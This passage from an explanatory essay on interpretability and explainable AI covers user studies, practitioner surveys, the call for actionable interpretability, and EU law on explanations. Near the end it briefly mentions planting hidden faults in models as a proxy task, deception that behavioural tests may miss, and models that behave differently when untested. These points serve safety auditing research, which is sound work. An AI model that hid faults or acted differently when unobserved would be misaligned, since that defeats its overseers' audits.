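Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they weren't significantly less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for use.

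The survey also asked what the scores in the plots meant. For explanations of a single prediction, 5.6 per cent of participants described the scores accurately, and 54.6 per cent didn't understand them at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. The argument over which version of the Shapley formula is correct matters little to readers who make that mistake, because they would misread the scores from any version.

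People who used the additive model read its plots more accurately and with less mental effort than people who used SHAP read theirs. This is some evidence for models that are interpretable by design, but the two tools also draw their plots differently, which may explain part of the advantage. People with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis, so the finding needs confirmation.

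### Good advice and bad advice

An explanation helps a loan officer if it makes her follow the model more often when the model is right or less often when the model is wrong. Two user studies from 2026 measured both effects for explanations written by language models.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that varied in persuasiveness. The explanations increased people's average reliance on the AI's predictions, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. People also took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive, and their decision times varied more.

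An equal rise in reliance on right and wrong advice doesn't fully explain why accuracy didn't improve. Suppose people choose between two answers and the AI is right three times in four. If explanations make them follow both right and wrong advice ten percentage points more often, they gain 7.5 correct answers in every hundred and lose 2.5. Reliance on wrong advice would have to rise three times as much as reliance on right advice to cancel the benefit. The actual increases may have been this uneven, or too small to visibly affect accuracy.

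*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction by showing participants the AI's prediction first and its explanation afterwards. The tasks included puzzles about visual patterns. When the prediction was wrong, participants answered correctly 33.67 per cent of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell slightly after they saw the explanation, from 64.81 to 62.04 per cent.

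On average, the explanations therefore didn't help people detect mistakes, but this result is considerably uncertain. The odds ratio comparing how explanations worked for right and wrong predictions was 0.83, where 1 would mean no difference. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.37 to 1.86, so the data are compatible with a fairly large difference in either direction.

Other experiments have had better results. The literature review in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites eight works reporting that people make better decisions when an AI's output comes with an explanation. In one study of stock-price predictions, explanations made people better at judging whether a classifier was right. The review concludes that explanations may improve decisions in some settings but also encourage people to agree uncritically. A meta-analysis cited in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive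 and Narrative LLM Explanations*, however, found that explanations based on features or rules often add no benefit beyond that of the prediction itself.

Perhaps the results differ because some explanations give people something they can check. If an explanation attributes a loan refusal to two late payments, a loan officer can look up the payments and find that one was a clerical error. If it shows only that debt contributed −35 points, she has no independent way to tell whether −35 is too much. Nobody has established that this is why the results differ, but researchers could test it by giving the same officers both kinds of explanation.

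Faithful explanations can also make people trust a good model too little. In an image classification study described in *Perceived System Predictability*, people who saw implausible explanations underestimated the system's accuracy, compared with people who saw plausible ones. The radiologist who rejects a good cancer model would make the same mistake. A company that wanted to avoid such reactions could choose explanations for their plausibility, but those explanations would reassure people even when the model was wrong.

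### What researchers study and practitioners use

Few papers on explanation methods include experiments with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers from the three main machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77 per cent proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11 per cent included a user study and only 11 per cent formally defined the objective. The survey didn't cover conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

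A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the papers and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88 per cent). If the model was wrong about 12 per cent of the time, the small percentages are unreliable, because even a low rate of false positives could account for much of an 11 per cent total. But errors at that rate could hardly reverse the finding that most papers propose methods and few test them on people.

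They also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. People could choose more than one answer to many of the questions.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
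| Didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation | 44.1% |
| Didn't evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Found explanations moderately or significantly helpful | 76.5% |

Only 34 people answered, so each one accounts for about three percentage points. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and they cite evidence from Kaur and colleagues that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. Some of the reported benefits may still be real, because more than half of the respondents wanted explanations for debugging, and a developer can confirm a suspected bug by looking at the data, even if the explanation that prompted the suspicion was poor. The answers are weaker evidence for the people who wanted explanations to increase trust, also more than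 half, because trust can rise whether or not the model deserves it.

Specialists in language processing were less positive when interviewed. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15, most of them from industry. The most common methods were SHAP, with eight users, and LIME, with seven. Eleven interviewees considered the methods they used insufficient for their goals. This finding doesn't contradict the survey, because an explanation can be helpful and still fall short of what someone needs. Both samples are too small to show how common either opinion is.

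The experts wanted explanations that were faithful to the model and easy to understand, but they had trouble establishing whether an explanation was either. They lacked agreed measures of quality and benchmarks for comparing methods. Explanations that were clear to them weren't always clear to their clients. One engineer, for example, had to interpret explanations of a model's decisions about medical texts without knowing enough medicine to tell whether the explanations made sense. Several experts also found that the methods took too much time and memory, or that nobody was maintaining the software.

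Many of the experts used explanations to justify a model's decisions and win people's trust. One said the purpose was "to remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". A persuasive explanation would do that even if the model were wrong. Trust is justified only if the explanation would have been less reassuring for a worse model. We can't take this for granted, because rearranging the plots in Kaur and colleagues' study barely affected people's willingness to deploy the model.

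### Judging interpretability by what it changes

Many practitioners who have an explanation don't know what to do with it. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 38.2 per cent had trouble fitting explanations into their work. They argue that this is partly because methods rarely specify what the user can change. A loan officer who learns that the model penalises late payments too heavily usually can't retrain it. She may be able to override a decision or report the problem, but an explanation written for a developer won't help her do either.

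Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions it leads people to make. They call work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people wouldn't have made without the insight.

Actionability has two dimensions in their account. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, and validation is how well evidence supports the action's usefulness. Suppose a researcher reports that the first bank's network contains a penalty, h₂, for debt and late payments. Her finding may be correct and interesting, but it is low on both dimensions. If she recommends that officers review every refused application that would have been approved without the penalty, her advice is concrete but untested.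 If the bank then reviews a random half of those applications and finds that the reviews correct many mistakes at a reasonable cost, her work is high on both.

Validation is essential, because people can act on an explanation and make things worse. The persuasive explanations written by language models changed people's decisions without making those decisions more accurate. Testing an action also requires a comparison, because the reviewed refusals alone don't show what the officers would have decided without the researcher's advice.

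Orgad and colleagues give examples of interpretability that led to useful actions. Researchers training robots from demonstrations used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helps or harms a model, to remove harmful demonstrations. They achieved the best results to date with 33 per cent of the original data. Other researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. This benefit depended on understanding the model, because the grandmasters couldn't have learned the concepts from the program's strength alone.

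But simpler methods often do as well or better. Interpretability researchers steer a language model, or change how it behaves, by finding a pattern in its activations and strengthening or weakening it. For example, they can make the model refuse more harmful requests. According to Orgad and colleagues, the benchmark AxBench showed that prompting (giving the model written instructions) and fine-tuning (training it further) often work better. They call comparing interpretability methods only with one another "grading on a curve", and want researchers to compare them with these alternatives too.

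This comparison is fair for anyone who just wants a model to behave differently. It is less relevant to other uses, such as auditing. A written instruction can change a model's answers, but an auditor can't use one to find out whether the model would behave differently when nobody was testing it. For an audit, it is more appropriate to compare an interpretability method with another way of finding hidden faults, such as extensive testing.

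Orgad and colleagues also criticise how the field reviews papers, arguing that reviewers can accept a paper for its novel method even if it has no application, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable.

David Bau, who had argued in 2017 that tests were not enough, objects that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will prove useful, and he defends curiosity-driven research. Orgad and colleagues agree that such research is valuable and don't ask every paper to have an immediate use. They want researchers to keep track collectively of what the field's findings make possible. This compromise is reasonable, but it gives reviewers little help in judging a single exploratory paper, whose uses may take years to appear.

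Another objection is that interpretability should serve only safety, because insights that improve performance could also make dangerous systems more capable. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader standard that includes both safety and performance. They don't explain how to weigh better performance against a possible increase in danger, so their standard wouldn't settle cases where the two conflict.

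The hardest question is whether interpretability can meet this standard. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives with little extra effort. They reply that the field is young and has already had some successes. The successes show that some methods are worth using. The field's youth is a reason to keep testing the others, but it isn't evidence that they will work.

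### The pragmatic turn

In late 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in the same direction, arguing for what they called a pragmatic approach. As Orgad and colleagues describe it, researchers should concentrate on solving specific problems instead of only trying to reverse-engineer models, and should measure their progress with proxy tasks. A proxy task stands in for a real goal that is hard to measure. For example, researchers might train a model with a hidden fault and compare how often investigators find it with and without a particular method.

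A proxy task provides the clear signal of progress that Moshkovitz and colleagues find missing from research on explanations. It also lets researchers abandon a method that doesn't work, even if they like the theory behind it. But researchers may get good at finding planted faults that look different from those that arise in ordinary training.

Some researchers still aim for a complete understanding of how models work. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list this ambitious approach and pragmatic interpretability among six research orientations. They argue for looking inside models because tests of behaviour may miss sophisticated failures such as deception. But they also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks. The data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues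 showed how easily this can happen, even with plots much simpler than a language model's activations.

AI companies have begun to use these methods to audit their own models. Orgad and colleagues cite the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic reported analysing the model's internal activations as part of a safety audit. They count this among their examples of work with high concreteness and high validation. Outsiders would find the analysis hard to repeat, because most interpretability methods require access to a model's weights and activations, and companies usually keep those of their most powerful models secret. For such models, the public has to rely on the company's own account unless the company gives independent auditors access.

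### What European law requires

The refused applicant has different needs from an auditor. The General Data Protection Regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but in 2017 lawyers were still disputing whether the regulation gave her a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the phrase means for people like her (case C-203/22).

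The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her personal data. Neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

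If the first bank were in the European Union, sending the applicant its network's eleven weights probably wouldn't satisfy the court, however faithful the weights are. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in their personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual explanation does this, so the bank could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if her debt had been 16 instead of 35.

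The court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. A regulator could therefore examine a formula that the applicant never sees and check whether the letter she received was faithful to it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation that deploys it, such as the bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must also come with instructions that cover matters such as its accuracy and known risks. If a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on the applicant, Article 86 lets her ask the bank for a clear and meaningful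 explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For uses such as credit scoring, they now begin on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

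Neither article prescribes an explanation method or requires the bank to test its letters on applicants. Some of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees complained that they couldn't tell what the new rules required of them. Applicants can also be confused by a letter that seemed clear to the lawyer who approved it. The bank could check whether its drafts are clear by giving them to a few hundred people and asking what the applicant would have to change to get the loan.
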